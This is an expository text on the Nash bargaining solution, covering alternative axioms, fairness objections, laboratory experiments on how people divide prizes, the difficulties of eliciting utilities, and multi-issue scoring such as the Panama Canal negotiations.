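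Scale invariance is no longer needed as an axiom, because there is no scale to change. *The Nash Solution*, a chapter of Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's textbook *A Course in Game Theory*, derives the solution from efficiency, symmetry and a new form of independence. The new condition keeps the set of agreements fixed and changes one person's preferences. If y is the solution and Jack becomes more afraid of demanding anything better than y, but feels the same about anything worse, then y should remain the solution. The chapter calls this the most problematic of the three axioms. De Clippel adds that it has little to do with Nash's original idea of removing options, and that the new symmetry axiom is harder to interpret than a requirement to treat both people alike.

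The product can also be interpreted as the probability that both sides accept a proposal. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, imagine a mediator who makes one proposal, which each side then accepts or rejects. Suppose she thinks Bill would accept a proposal with probability 0.8 and Jack with probability 0.6. If their decisions are independent, both will accept with probability 0.48. A proposal that each would accept with probability 0.7 is slightly better, at 0.49. She can maximise this product without knowing how either man feels about lotteries, but she needs good estimates of what they will accept.

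*Bargaining via Weber's law* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) starts from the psychological finding that people notice a change only if it is a large enough fraction of what they already have. If both bargainers have the same small threshold for noticing a percentage change in their gains, they reach Nash's solution. If Bill notices changes of at least 1 per cent and Jack notices only those of at least 2 per cent, they reach a weighted Nash solution in which Bill's weight is ⅔.

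### Need and desert

Even if risk explains what the product means, it may be a poor basis for deciding who should get what. Bastianello and LiCalzi consider two people who value money linearly and bargain over a prize worth €1 to one of them and €1,000 to the other. Nash's solution divides it as if it were worth €1 to both. Under scale invariance, Jack can't gain by inflating his numbers, but he also can't use them to show that he really does have more at stake.

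INET borrows two more cases from other writers. In the first, from Amartya Sen, workers accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Their desperation counts in the solution only as a low disagreement point, which reduces their share. In the second, two tourists are walking on a Greek island when one finds $100. She needs a passport to change it into euros, and only her companion is carrying one. If they have the same utility function, the solution is an equal split, although both might think the finder deserves more.

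Rubinstein and colleagues' restatement addresses these cases if the solution is a forecast. When either side can walk away, each side's willingness to take risks clearly affects who gives in. Need affects the result by changing that willingness, though this does not make the result just.

Mariotti begins his defence of the solution as fair by granting part of the objection. If an arbitrator knew that playing the trumpet added twice as much to one neighbour's well-being as playing the drums added to the other's, Mariotti thinks the arbitrator should use that knowledge when dividing the practice time. But an arbitrator usually won't have it, which is a good reason not to guess at fine differences in well-being. It is a weaker reason to ignore whether someone is starving or who found the money, because an arbitrator can often establish these facts without knowing what anyone thinks or feels.

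### Five bargains with one graph

De Clippel objects that a graph of utilities also leaves out what the parties are bargaining over. He describes five problems that have the same graph, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). In each of the versions below, the bargainers are Bill and Jack, who can use lotteries and get nothing without a deal.

| What they can share | How they value it | Nash's solution |
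|---|---|---|
| $4 in whole dollars | both value money linearly | $2 each |
| Jack gets $0, $1, $2, $3 or $4, and Bill gets up to $16, $9, $4, $1 or $0 respectively | both value money linearly | a coin toss between $16 for Bill and $4 for Jack |
| $4 in whole dollars | Bill enjoys risk and Jack is cautious | a coin toss for the $4, or a lottery that both like equally well |
| the same sums as in the second problem | Bill is cautious and Jack values money linearly | $4 for Bill and $2 for Jack |
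| four apples and four bananas | Bill cares only about the number of fruits, and Jack likes an even mixture | two apples and two bananas each |

In the first problem the two men are in the same position, so an equal split is a natural result of equal bargaining skill. In the second, Bill can get four times as much money as Jack. Nash's symmetry axiom still applies because the graph is symmetric, but it is hard to say what makes the two men's positions equal. De Clippel objects that Nash's theory assumes from the start, without an argument, that the five problems should be treated alike, though he doesn't claim that treating them alike must be wrong.

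An example from the economist John Roemer makes the assumption look stranger. Either one person gets a silver dollar, or the other gets a Rolls-Royce, or neither gets anything. Nash's solution is a coin toss between the dollar and the car. Attitudes to risk make no difference, because each person can get only a prize or nothing and so wants the highest chance of the prize. Roemer expected the two to agree on a much higher chance for the dollar. De Clippel remarks that in the first person's place he would let the other have the car, because he would value giving someone a Rolls-Royce more than getting a dollar. Both responses depend on what the prizes are, which the graph does not show.

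De Clippel responds by rebuilding the theory on goods and preferences. He restates the axioms so that symmetry means treating the two people alike, and independence concerns the removal of actual outcomes. Many rules satisfy the restated axioms. One of them equalises the sums of money that the two people would accept in place of the agreement. If the choice is between $1 for Bill and $100,000 for Jack, and both value money linearly, Nash's solution is again a coin toss. The equalising rule gives Bill his dollar with a probability of 99.999 per cent, because Jack's remaining chance is then also worth about a dollar.

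To recover Nash's solution, de Clippel adds the condition that the result must not depend on how people rank things they can't get in this bargain. Jack can get $100,000 or nothing, so the result must not depend on how he would compare a small chance of $100,000 with a certain dollar. With this condition and a few technical ones, only Nash's rule remains. A similar result holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but only when people bargain over more than one good.

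The condition is reasonable for predicting how people will bargain. If a bargaining procedure can end only in one of the available outcomes, preferences about anything else can't affect what rational people do in it. An arbitrator has less reason to accept the condition, because he can also consider outcomes that aren't available. For example, he can look up the very different prices of a silver dollar and a Rolls-Royce, even if neither person can take the cash.

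## Do people who bargain reach the Nash solution?

Suppose two people divide $100, and one leaves with $33 and the other with $67. If both value money linearly, Nash's solution predicts $50 each. If the first person's utility is instead the square root of his share, and the second still values money linearly, it predicts almost exactly the split they reached. With a suitable choice of utilities, Nash's solution fits any split that gives both people something, so we can test it only if we know their utilities before they bargain.

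Researchers can't test the Nash solution properly by measuring the players' utilities after the talks. Roth and Malouf (1982) point out in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* that a researcher could then always say the talks had changed those utilities in whatever way fit the model. Data from real negotiations don't help much either, because outside a laboratory we can't readily observe how willing people are to take risks, as Roth (1986) notes in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*.

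### Dividing a dollar

The first experimenters assumed that everyone values money linearly. In 1975 Nydegger and Owen seated 30 pairs of undergraduates face to face and gave each pair one of three problems. For each problem, all ten pairs reached the same agreement.

| What A and B divided | Nash's solution | What all ten pairs did |
|---|---|---|
| a dollar | 50 cents each | 50 cents each |
| a dollar, of which B could take at most 60 cents | 50 cents each | 50 cents each |
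| 60 chips, worth 1 cent each to A and 2 cents each to B | 30 cents for A, 60 for B | 40 cents each |

The second result supports independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the limit on B made no difference. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given A 62.5 cents. The third result contradicts scale invariance. Under that axiom, the higher value of B's chips is only a change of unit, so each player should have received half the chips.

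According to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, game theorists objected that an experiment can't fairly test Nash's theory if the experimenters assume that everyone has the same utility function, because the theory attributes every difference between bargainers to a difference in their utilities.

That complaint doesn't really explain the third result. When A and B have 40 cents each, moving a chip from A to B costs A one cent and gives B two. If they have the same utility function for money, whatever its shape, B's utility rises by about twice the percentage that A's falls, and the Nash product goes up. To defend the forecast, we would have to suppose that the player whose chips were worth less happened to be much bolder in all ten pairs. A better objection is that the sums were tiny and the players sat at the same table, so they may have cared more about looking reasonable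 than about the money.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In 1979 Roth and Malouf found a way to know the players' utilities without assuming that they all feel the same about money. Two players bargain over how to divide lottery tickets, and each has his own large prize and small prize. A player who gets 40 per cent of the tickets has a 40 per cent chance of winning his large prize and otherwise gets his small one. If they fail to agree in time, both get their small prizes.

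We found Mr. Smith's utility for a Buick by looking for a lottery between a Cadillac and no car that he liked as much as the Buick. In Roth and Malouf's game, every agreement is already a lottery of this kind. If we set the utility of a player's large prize at 1 and of his small prize at 0, 40 per cent of the tickets has a utility of 0.4. This is true whether he is cautious or bold, because caution affects choices among three or more outcomes and each player here has only two.

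The size of a prize affects only the unit of utility. If the players can divide the tickets as they like, the graph is the same triangle for a $1 prize as for a $1,000 prize, and Nash's solution gives each player half the tickets. It also shouldn't matter whether the players know each other's prizes, because they both know how the tickets are divided and so already know each other's utilities, as Nash requires. The design still assumes that each player cares only about his own prize.

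Roth and Malouf had 19 pairs of players bargain anonymously by typing messages at computer terminals. Each player played four games against different opponents, and the small prize was always zero. Eleven pairs knew both large prizes, while in the other eight each player knew only his own. The last two columns show player 1's average percentage of the tickets minus player 2's. This difference is zero under Nash's solution.

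| Large prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Knew both prizes | Knew only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When the prizes are unequal, the two players have equal expected winnings if player 1 gets 75 per cent of the tickets, 50 percentage points more than player 2. Among players who knew both prizes, the average agreements fell between this division and an equal split of the tickets, but Roth reports that individual agreements clustered around one or the other.

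Scale invariance fails here even without the assumption that utility is linear in money. The effect of information is a more serious problem for the theory. Both columns have the same graph in each row, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which also depends only on the graph, could not explain the difference between them either.

One possible explanation is that players who know both prizes can make more arguments. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 test of this in which the prizes were numbers of chips. Some players knew how many chips their opponent could win but not what those chips were worth. A player with fewer chips to win could have demanded more tickets to make up for it, as players with smaller cash prizes had done. But these pairs tended to split the tickets equally, so a difference in chips did not affect the split the way a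 difference in money had.

### Dividing chips

When players knew only their own prizes, they agreed on the Nash solution, but they might just have been splitting whatever they were bargaining over in half. Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment distinguished between the two explanations. In it, 46 pairs played 184 games, in which they divided chips that they could exchange for cash.

In half of the games, each chip that player 2 gave up made two available to player 1, so player 1 could get up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75. If small sums of money have linear utility, Nash's solution gives 75 chips to player 1 and 37.5 to player 2. Players who knew only what their own chips were worth mostly took 50 each. On average, player 1 got between 2 and 7 chips more than player 2, compared with 37.5 more under Nash's solution. So scale invariance failed even when the players couldn't compare their earnings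 in money.

Other pairs knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's. Of their 41 efficient agreements, 37 fell between giving both players equal numbers of chips and giving them equal money.

This experiment again assumed linear utility, which Roth and Malouf defended by noting that comparable games with lottery tickets had given similar results. The results fit the other axioms well. Preventing player 2 from taking more than 60 chips made no significant difference, as the independence axiom requires. Only seven games ended without a deal, and 164 of the 177 agreements were efficient. According to the Stanford slides, most readers had taken the axiom that failed as only a statement about which features of the numbers are meaningful.

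### Who knows about the prizes

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested whose knowledge of the prizes affected how players divided the tickets in a lottery game. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, so giving the $5 player 80 per cent of the tickets would make their expected winnings equal, at $4 each. The experiment varied which players knew both prizes and whether the instructions told both players who knew what. When the instructions did so, this information was common knowledge, meaning that each player knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on.

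A cluster of 80–20 agreements appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes. When only the $20 player knew both, or neither player did, agreements clustered around 50–50.

This matters for the most obvious defence of Nash's solution, that the players care about each other's winnings and the experimenters left this out of their utilities. If $20 players had wanted equality for its own sake, those who knew about the gap should have given up tickets without being asked. A dislike of coming out behind would fit better, since a $5 player can't feel it until he learns about the other prize. Or he may just be using the gap as an argument for more tickets once he knows about it.

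Many pairs failed to agree at all. The table shows how often this happened.

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| neither player | 14% | 8% |
| only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| both players | 17% | 26% |

Every failure is inefficient, because both players would have preferred almost any division of the tickets to none. Bargaining failed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes but couldn't be sure that the $20 player didn't know them too. The $20 player might honestly doubt that his opponent's prize was only $5, and the $5 player could not tell whether this doubt was real or a bargaining ploy. Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments*, put failures across this series of experiments at 10 to 20 per cent, and link them to disputes over which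 obvious division to accept.

When the information was not common knowledge, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms but reached fewer deals than $5 players who knew only their own prize. Roth found that the two effects cancelled out, so the better-informed players could not have earned more by behaving like the others.

### Testing the effect of caution

The lottery-ticket games varied things that should make no difference under Nash's theory. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker also tested the effect of players' caution, which should matter. They first asked people to choose between safe payments and gambles, such as $5 for certain or a lottery with prizes of $16 and $4. Then they matched more cautious players with less cautious ones in games with a large prize, a small prize and a payment for not reaching a deal.

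Caution can help a bargainer when a deal might leave him worse off than no deal. More cautious players should therefore get better terms when the no-deal payment is larger than the small prize than when it is smaller. Roth reports that the results supported this prediction, but that the effect was smaller than some of the effects of knowing the prizes. The theory allows people to differ only in caution and leaves out whether they know each other's prizes. Caution might matter more with larger sums.

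### Learning what to expect

Schelling thought bargainers need a clue to settle on the same division, and Roth and Schoumaker tried to create one. In their experiment, one player in each pair could win $40 and the other $10. Each person played 25 games, the first 15 against a computer that they believed was another person. The computer's play led some groups to expect equal shares of the tickets and others to expect 80 per cent for the $10 player. In the remaining games, players bargained with others from their own group and could see how each opponent had done recently. Groups with different expectations got different payoffs, although their utilities and possible agreements were the same.

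Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, studied how long such habits last. Their players made simultaneous demands, as in Nash's 1953 model, without knowing exactly how much was available. They earned lottery tickets, each giving a 1 per cent chance of winning $10. Groups of 12 first played ten practice games against computer opponents whose demands moved towards one of four solutions, and then played 40 real games against each other. The table shows how far, in tickets, the groups' median demands were from the solution they had practised.

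| Solution practised | Tickets for players 1 and 2 | Distance at start of real games | Distance at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 and 4.1 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 and 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Nash | 8.4 and 2.9 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Largest sum | 9.9 and 2.1 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

Only the groups that had practised Nash's solution ended closer to it than they began. This result doesn't clearly favour Nash's solution, because players could change their demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, and the rounding created 12 equilibria, from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5). That range includes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but not the equal-gains or largest-sum solutions. Groups that had practised equal gains ended with player 1's median demand between 6.35 and 7.2, closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than to Nash's.

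So the experiment is better evidence that people learn to respond to incentives than that they maximise the Nash product. By the end, the typical median player could gain only about a third of a cent per game by changing his demand. The screen showed players how much each possible demand would earn against the other players' latest demands, but five further groups played without this aid and behaved in much the same way.

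Binmore and colleagues also asked the players afterwards what would have been fair. Each group's median answer was close to what that group had ended up doing, though individual answers varied a lot. If people's ideas of fairness adapt this quickly to what they are used to, surveys of those ideas are an unreliable way to choose between rules.

### Measuring utilities before the talks

In *Assessing the Predictive Accuracy of Two Utility-Based Theories in a Marketing Channel*, Eliashberg, LaTour and colleagues (1986) took the more direct approach of measuring each person's utilities. They paired 56 executives with each other and 140 business students with each other. In each pair, one person played a manufacturer's sales manager and the other a retailer's buyer, and they negotiated the price and quantity of an order of ski caps, choosing among 45 possible deals. Before the main negotiation,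 the experimenters asked each person to choose between lotteries over profits and used the choices to draw that person's utility function. They also told everyone how much profit to expect from another firm if the talks failed.

Of the 98 pairs, five failed to agree and four had missing data. For the other 89, the table compares Nash's solution with the deal that has the largest sum of utilities and with a deal picked at random.

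| | Nash | Largest sum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with buyers' actual utilities | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with sellers' actual utilities | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Average error, as a share of the possible range | 15% | 19.5% | 26.5% |
| Pairs where it correctly predicted who got more utility | 71% | 62% | 54% |

Nash's solution also had smaller errors than two more elaborate formulas that used the parties' own ratings of their bargaining power. It did about as well when the parties could not see each other's utilities, perhaps because they revealed enough during the talks. It consistently predicted too much for sellers and too little for buyers. On average, buyers earned $69,850 in profit and sellers earned $63,990.

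This is the best result for the forecast in any of these experiments, and it comes from a setting closer to business than dividing tickets. But Eliashberg and colleagues did not compare Nash's solution with a rule that equalises profits, which Roth's players tended towards when they could see the money. We therefore can't tell whether the measured utilities were needed to forecast this well.

### Newer experiments

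Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the axioms one by one with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. The experimenters used 12 versions of the problem, varying how many eggs each player's hens laid, how heavily large producers were taxed, and how many hens each player got if there was no deal. They treated money as utility, as Nydegger and Owen had.

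Their results support efficiency, symmetry and independence, and again reject scale invariance. Equal earnings were the most common agreement. In five of the versions, an equal split gave one player less than his no-deal payment, and a significant fraction of pairs still chose it. They rarely did so when it would have cost him 62 per cent or more of that payment. Overall, the agreements were closest to an equal split with each player's no-deal payment as a minimum. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both predicted the agreements poorly.

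A player who accepts less than his no-deal payment clearly wants something besides money for himself. His earnings then don't measure his utility, so these agreements don't directly contradict Nash's solution. But to predict such agreements with the solution, researchers would have to measure, before the bargaining starts, how players feel about each other's earnings.

Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2025), in *Bargaining under liquidity constraints*, compared Nash's solution with a proportional rule, which gives the two sides gains in a fixed ratio. Their buyers and sellers negotiated how much of a good the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021) explain in a working paper that the two rules give the same result when the buyer has plenty of tokens. From trades where this was the case, they estimated that buyers and sellers had equal bargaining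 weights, which means the proportional rule gives both sides equal gains.

The rules predict different outcomes when the buyer is short of tokens. Suppose he pays everything he has, and the seller produces just enough for both to gain equally. One more unit would be worth more to the buyer than it would cost the seller, so producing it would raise the Nash product. Under Nash's solution, the seller therefore produces more, and the buyer gains more than the seller. Duffy and colleagues found strong evidence for equal gains.

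### Forecast and advice

Nash's solution correctly predicts some features of bargaining. People usually reach efficient agreements, options they wouldn't have chosen have little effect on what they agree to, and caution has the predicted effect when experimenters measure it. But utilities and a disagreement point are not enough to predict an agreement. To forecast a real negotiation, one would also want to know whether the parties can compare their payoffs in money and what people in their position are used to getting.

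An arbitrator could accept all of this and still recommend Nash's solution, because he may think people should bargain differently. He might even see the experiments as a reason to step in, since a third of the pairs in one of Roth and Murnighan's conditions reached no deal.

An arbitrator would still have to get the parties to accept his advice. With prizes of $20 and $5, Nash's solution gives each player half the lottery tickets, worth $10 on average to one and $2.50 to the other. A $5 player who knows this will ask why the difference doesn't count. The arbitrator can answer that he has no way to tell how much a dollar means to either player, but the $5 player may reply that the arbitrator should then treat their dollars as equal.

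## Why is it hard to measure what people want from a settlement?

An arbitrator can't work out Nash's solution until he knows both parties' utility functions. He has to find these out by asking questions or watching what people choose, which decision analysts call elicitation. In theory he only has to offer each party a few lotteries and write down the answers, but in practice the answers depend on how he asks.

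### Two ways to ask the same question

Analysts usually ask people to compare a certain outcome with a lottery between a better and a worse one, a question called the standard gamble. Suppose Bill and Jack are dividing $100 and get nothing if they don't reach a deal. We set Jack's utility at 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing, and we want to find his utility for $40.

The arbitrator can ask Jack what chance of getting $100, or else nothing, he would like as much as $40 for certain. If he says 50 per cent, $40 has a utility of 0.5 for him, on a scale where nothing is 0 and $100 is 1.

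The arbitrator can also fix the probability and have Jack choose between a coin toss for $100 and various sums for certain. If he likes $40 as much as the coin toss, the utility of $40 is again 0.5. More coin tosses give other points on the curve. A sum he likes as much as a coin toss between $40 and $100 has a utility of 0.75, and one he likes as much as a coin toss between $40 and nothing has a utility of 0.25.

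If Jack's preferences meet Nash's assumptions, both versions of the question give the same utilities. *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) re-examined 28 utility curves from earlier studies and found signs that real people's answers give different ones. For outcomes below some target, 16 of the 17 curves from studies that asked for sure amounts showed people seeking risk, while 9 of the 11 from studies that asked for probabilities showed people avoiding it. Above the target, 13 of the 17 sure-amount curves showed people avoiding risk, and 8 of the 11 probability curves showed people seeking it. But these were different people in different studies, so the questions might not explain the difference.

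Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, dealt with this by asking the same people both questions. People who had named a sure amount for a lottery later named a probability for a matching choice, or the reverse. In our example, if Jack has said that the coin toss is worth $40, he should later say that $40 is worth a 50 per cent chance of $100. All four experiments produced serious inconsistencies. Random mistakes could not explain the pattern, nor could deliberate misrepresentation alone.

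Their preferred explanation is that asking for a probability changes what people compare the lottery with. Once Jack is offered a sure $40, he may think of it as his. The lottery then looks like a chance to win another $60 or lose $40, instead of a chance to win $100. Most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. So Jack might demand a 60 per cent chance of winning before he gives up the $40, and his utility for $40 would be measured as 0.6 instead of 0.5.

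People also distort probabilities. Suppose Jack values money linearly but treats a 50 per cent chance as if it were 42 per cent. He will say that the coin toss for $100 is worth $42. If the arbitrator then asks what chance of $100 is worth $42, he will say 50 per cent. Jack passes the consistency test, but the arbitrator will conclude that his utility curve bends when it is straight.

Other details that shouldn't matter change the answers. Hershey and colleagues list the sizes of the prizes and probabilities, whether a lottery mixes gains with losses, whether the person is taking on a risk or getting rid of one, and the story that goes with the question.

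### The trade-off method

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) proposed a way to keep probabilities out of the calculation. In one of their experiments, people imagined investing in a country where one of two candidates was about to win an election. The table shows what each investment would pay, in thousands of German marks or Dutch guilders.

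| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Common investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | Y |

Each person named the value of Y that would make the two investments equally good. Call this answer x₁, and let p be the probability that candidate 2 wins. The two investments have the same expected utility, so

p × [u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − p) × [u(80) − u(10)].

Wakker and Deneffe then replaced the 100 in the table with x₁ and asked for a new value of Y, which we can call x₂. The right-hand side of the equation stays the same, so

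u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(100).

The probability drops out, so going from x₁ to x₂ adds as much utility as going from 100 to x₁, whatever the person thinks of the candidates' chances and however he distorts them, as long as he does so the same way each time. Two more questions give x₃ and x₄. For 13 finance researchers, the average answers for x₁ to x₄ were 215, 345, 503 and 709. The steps get larger because each extra mark adds less utility than the one before.

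Wakker and Deneffe used these answers to check the standard gamble. Since x₂ is halfway between 100 and x₄ in utility, people should value it the same as a gamble with equal chances of winning 100 or x₄. They ran a similar experiment in which people chose between operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live.

| Sure amount | Chance it should be worth | Average answer, money | Average answer, years of life |
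|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 25% | 35.8% | 53.5% |
| x₂ | 50% | 56.3% | 69.8% |
| x₃ | 75% | 79.3% | 87.5% |

Questions about probabilities made people look much more cautious than the trade-off method did. Questions about sure amounts gave results in between, and the results for money did not differ significantly from those of the trade-off method. But the trade-off questions always came first, so the order may explain some of the gap.

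The method needs more questions and more complicated lotteries, and a mistake in one answer carries over into all the later ones. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, had already criticised the standard methods because they chain answers in this way. In the experiment on years of life, Wakker and Deneffe had to drop 13 of the 54 participants, mostly because their answers were incomplete, broke basic rules or went past the end of the scale. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, suggest keeping the standard gamble and correcting the answers for typical distortions. In their experiment, the corrections removed the gap between the two versions of the question.

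### How much one answer matters

Suppose Bill values money linearly, and the arbitrator only has time to ask Jack how much a coin toss for $100 is worth to him. Jack says $40. To get Jack's whole utility curve from one answer, the arbitrator has to assume its shape. If he assumes that Jack's utility from a share x of the money is x^r, then 0.4^r must equal 0.5, so r is about 0.756. Nash's solution gives Jack r / (1 + r) of the money, or about $43.10. If Jack said $30 instead, he would get about $36.50.

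| What Jack says the coin toss is worth | Jack's share | His share on an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $40 | $43.10 | $45.20 |
| $30 | $36.50 | $40.50 |

Jack gets $6.60 less if he answers $30 instead of $40. The last column uses another common curve, on which adding the same amount to every prize in a gamble doesn't change how cautious a person is about it. With an answer of $30, switching curves moves $4 from one man to the other, and neither has said anything that would show which curve is right.

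The type of question matters about as much. If Jack says that the coin toss is worth $40 but that $40 is worth a 60 per cent chance of $100, his second answer gives him only $35.80. Wakker and Deneffe's averages give a rough idea of how large this problem usually is. If Jack's answers followed the pattern of their averages for money, the middle question in each series would give him $48.20 by the trade-off method, $47.30 by asking for a sure amount and $43.60 by asking for a probability. The pattern for years of life would give him about $45, $40 and $30.

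It isn't obvious whether to correct for Jack's distortion of probabilities. In the earlier example, where he treats 50 per cent as 42 per cent, the Nash solution gives him $44.40 if his utility is measured with the coin-toss question. It would give him $50 with the trade-off method, which would find that he values money linearly. Wakker and Deneffe think people should follow expected utility theory, so they treat the distortion as an error to remove. But if Jack fears a 50 per cent risk more than he should, he will also fear it in the talks, so $44.40 could be the better forecast.

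### Settlements with many issues

Most disputes involve more than a sum of money. A contract with eight open issues and five options for each has 5⁸ = 390,625 possible packages, and nobody can answer a standard gamble for each of them. The usual shortcut is additive scoring, which values a package by adding up weighted scores for its issues. On each issue, a party scores the worst option 0 and the best 100, then decides where the other three fall between them. That takes 24 judgments across the eight issues. Weighting the issues takes seven more, because the weights must add up to 100 and the first seven determine the eighth. These 31 judgments are enough to score every package. Nash used the same shortcut when he valued nine objects for Bill and Jack instead of valuing all 512 ways to divide them.

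The shortcut works only if the value of one issue doesn't depend on how the parties settle another. Suppose two divorcing parents disagree about who keeps the house and who has the children on school nights. The house is next to the school, so for one of them the packages are worth:

| What she gets | Value to her |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| the house only | 20 |
| school nights only | 30 |
| both | 100 |

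Suppose a parent values the house at 20 if she doesn't have the children on school nights and at 70 if she does. No single score for the house is right in both cases. If the arbitrator asks about each issue separately, he will get 20 for the house and 30 for school nights, and will value the two together at 50 instead of 100. He might then recommend a deal that lets her have the children on school nights but gives the house to the other parent in return for something she values at 40, which is less than the 70 she loses.

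He could treat the house and the school nights as one issue and score the combinations. In the eight-issue contract, joining two issues creates a single issue with 25 options and raises the number of judgments from 31 to 47. This is manageable for one pair, but the advantage of scoring issues separately soon disappears if every issue depends on the others.

The utilities in Nash's solution must also describe a person's choices between lotteries. Suppose one coin toss gives a parent either both things she wants or neither, and another gives her one of the two at random. Under additive scoring, the two tosses have equal value, but a parent who dreads ending up with nothing will prefer the second. Her scores may therefore rank all the packages correctly and still give the wrong Nash solution.

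Another common error is to weight an issue by how important it sounds. Vetschera (2006) explains in *Preference Structures of Negotiators and Negotiation Outcomes* that a weight strictly measures how much utility rises when an issue goes from its worst available option to its best. Vetschera's negotiators were trading bicycle parts at prices from $3.47 to $4.37. If the prices had differed by 9 cents instead of 90, a buyer who valued every cent equally should have given price a tenth of its former weight relative to the other issues. A buyer who kept the old weight because price seemed most important would have made large concessions on delivery to save a few cents.

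The list of issues can also distort the weights. If a negotiator splits money into salary, bonus and pension and feels each one deserves some points, money may get more points in total than it would as a single issue. An analyst can test for this by asking about specific exchanges, such as whether a buyer would pay 45 cents more per part to get delivery in 20 days instead of 60.

### Scoring the Panama Canal

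Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) describes an attempt to score the 1970s negotiations between the United States and Panama over the Panama Canal. Analysts working with the American side divided 100 points among ten issues for each country. The last column shows who gets each issue under Nash's solution, assuming that failing to reach a deal is worth zero to both countries and that they can divide any issue between them.

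| Issue | United States | Panama | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence rights | 22 | 9 | United States |
| use rights | 22 | 15 | United States |
| land and water | 15 | 15 | mostly Panama |
| expansion rights | 14 | 3 | United States |
| duration | 11 | 15 | Panama |
| expansion routes | 6 | 5 | United States |
| compensation | 4 | 11 | Panama |
| jurisdiction | 2 | 7 | Panama |
| US military rights | 2 | 7 | Panama |
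| defence role of Panama | 2 | 13 | Panama |

Each country ends up with 66 of its 100 points. Splitting every issue evenly would have given each only 50, so the scores help in finding a better deal. But the United States gets two fifteenths of what it wanted on land and water, and a diplomat can't work out from the scores what two fifteenths of that position would be.

The American negotiators could check the first column against their own views, but the second was their side's estimate of what Panama wanted. Suppose the estimate misplaced ten of Panama's points, and Panama really put 25 on use rights and 5 on land and water. Nash's solution would then give Panama about three quarters of the use rights and the United States all of the land and water. Panama would get 71 points and the United States 63. The package in the table would give Panama only 57.

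*Negotiation of International Oil Tanker Standards* (1980) describes how the American team used a similar model to prepare for an international conference on oil tanker safety and pollution. Many countries disagreed about the proposals, so the analysts built the other countries' views into the model and refined it during the weeks of preparation. The team wanted to know how to negotiate, which requires less precision than choosing the final settlement.

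### How accurately do negotiators score packages?

Much of the evidence comes from Inspire, an online system that people have used for practice negotiations since 1996. In Vetschera's data, buyers and sellers of bicycle parts negotiated over price, delivery time, payment terms and returns, with 180 possible contracts. Users first weighted the four issues and scored the 15 options within them. Inspire then showed them the total scores it had calculated for some complete contracts, and they could change any total that looked wrong.

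About 23 per cent of the 5,143 users scored the options more than once, and one did so 49 times. Some may have been correcting mistakes, since about a third of the new scores came within ten minutes of the old ones. But 42 per cent came at least a week later, so some users may have changed their minds about what they wanted. The users had made up their own preferences for the exercise, so Vetschera had no correct answers to compare the scores with.

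Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2018), in *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems*, could check negotiators' scores against correct ones. They studied 353 pairs of Inspire users who negotiated a recording contract, one as agent for a musician and the other for an entertainment company. Each agent received a description of the client's preferences in words and bar charts, and the lengths of the bars gave the client's exact scores. Only 23 per cent of the musician's agents and 31 per cent of the company's agents produced scores that put everything in the right order.

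Both agents got the order right in only 32 pairs. Wachowicz and Roszkowska calculated Nash's solution from those agents' scores and compared it with the solution from the clients' own scores.

| | Result for the 32 most accurate pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct Nash package | 9 pairs |
| Package that another would improve on for a client at no cost to the other | 6 pairs |
| Average Nash product, by the clients' scores | 6,101 |
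| Highest possible Nash product | 6,384 |

The average product is only 4 per cent below the maximum, about what we would see if each client lost 2 per cent of his score. But results differ widely between clients. The correct package is worth 84 points to the musician, while the packages in the table's 32 cases are worth between 68 and 91. These cases also come from the best scorers in the study, and the other 321 pairs probably did worse.

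Wachowicz and Roszkowska also simulated an easier task, in which agents only rank 13 complete contracts and a computer works out the scores. This method found the correct package for just 5 of the 32 pairs, though its average product was about the same.

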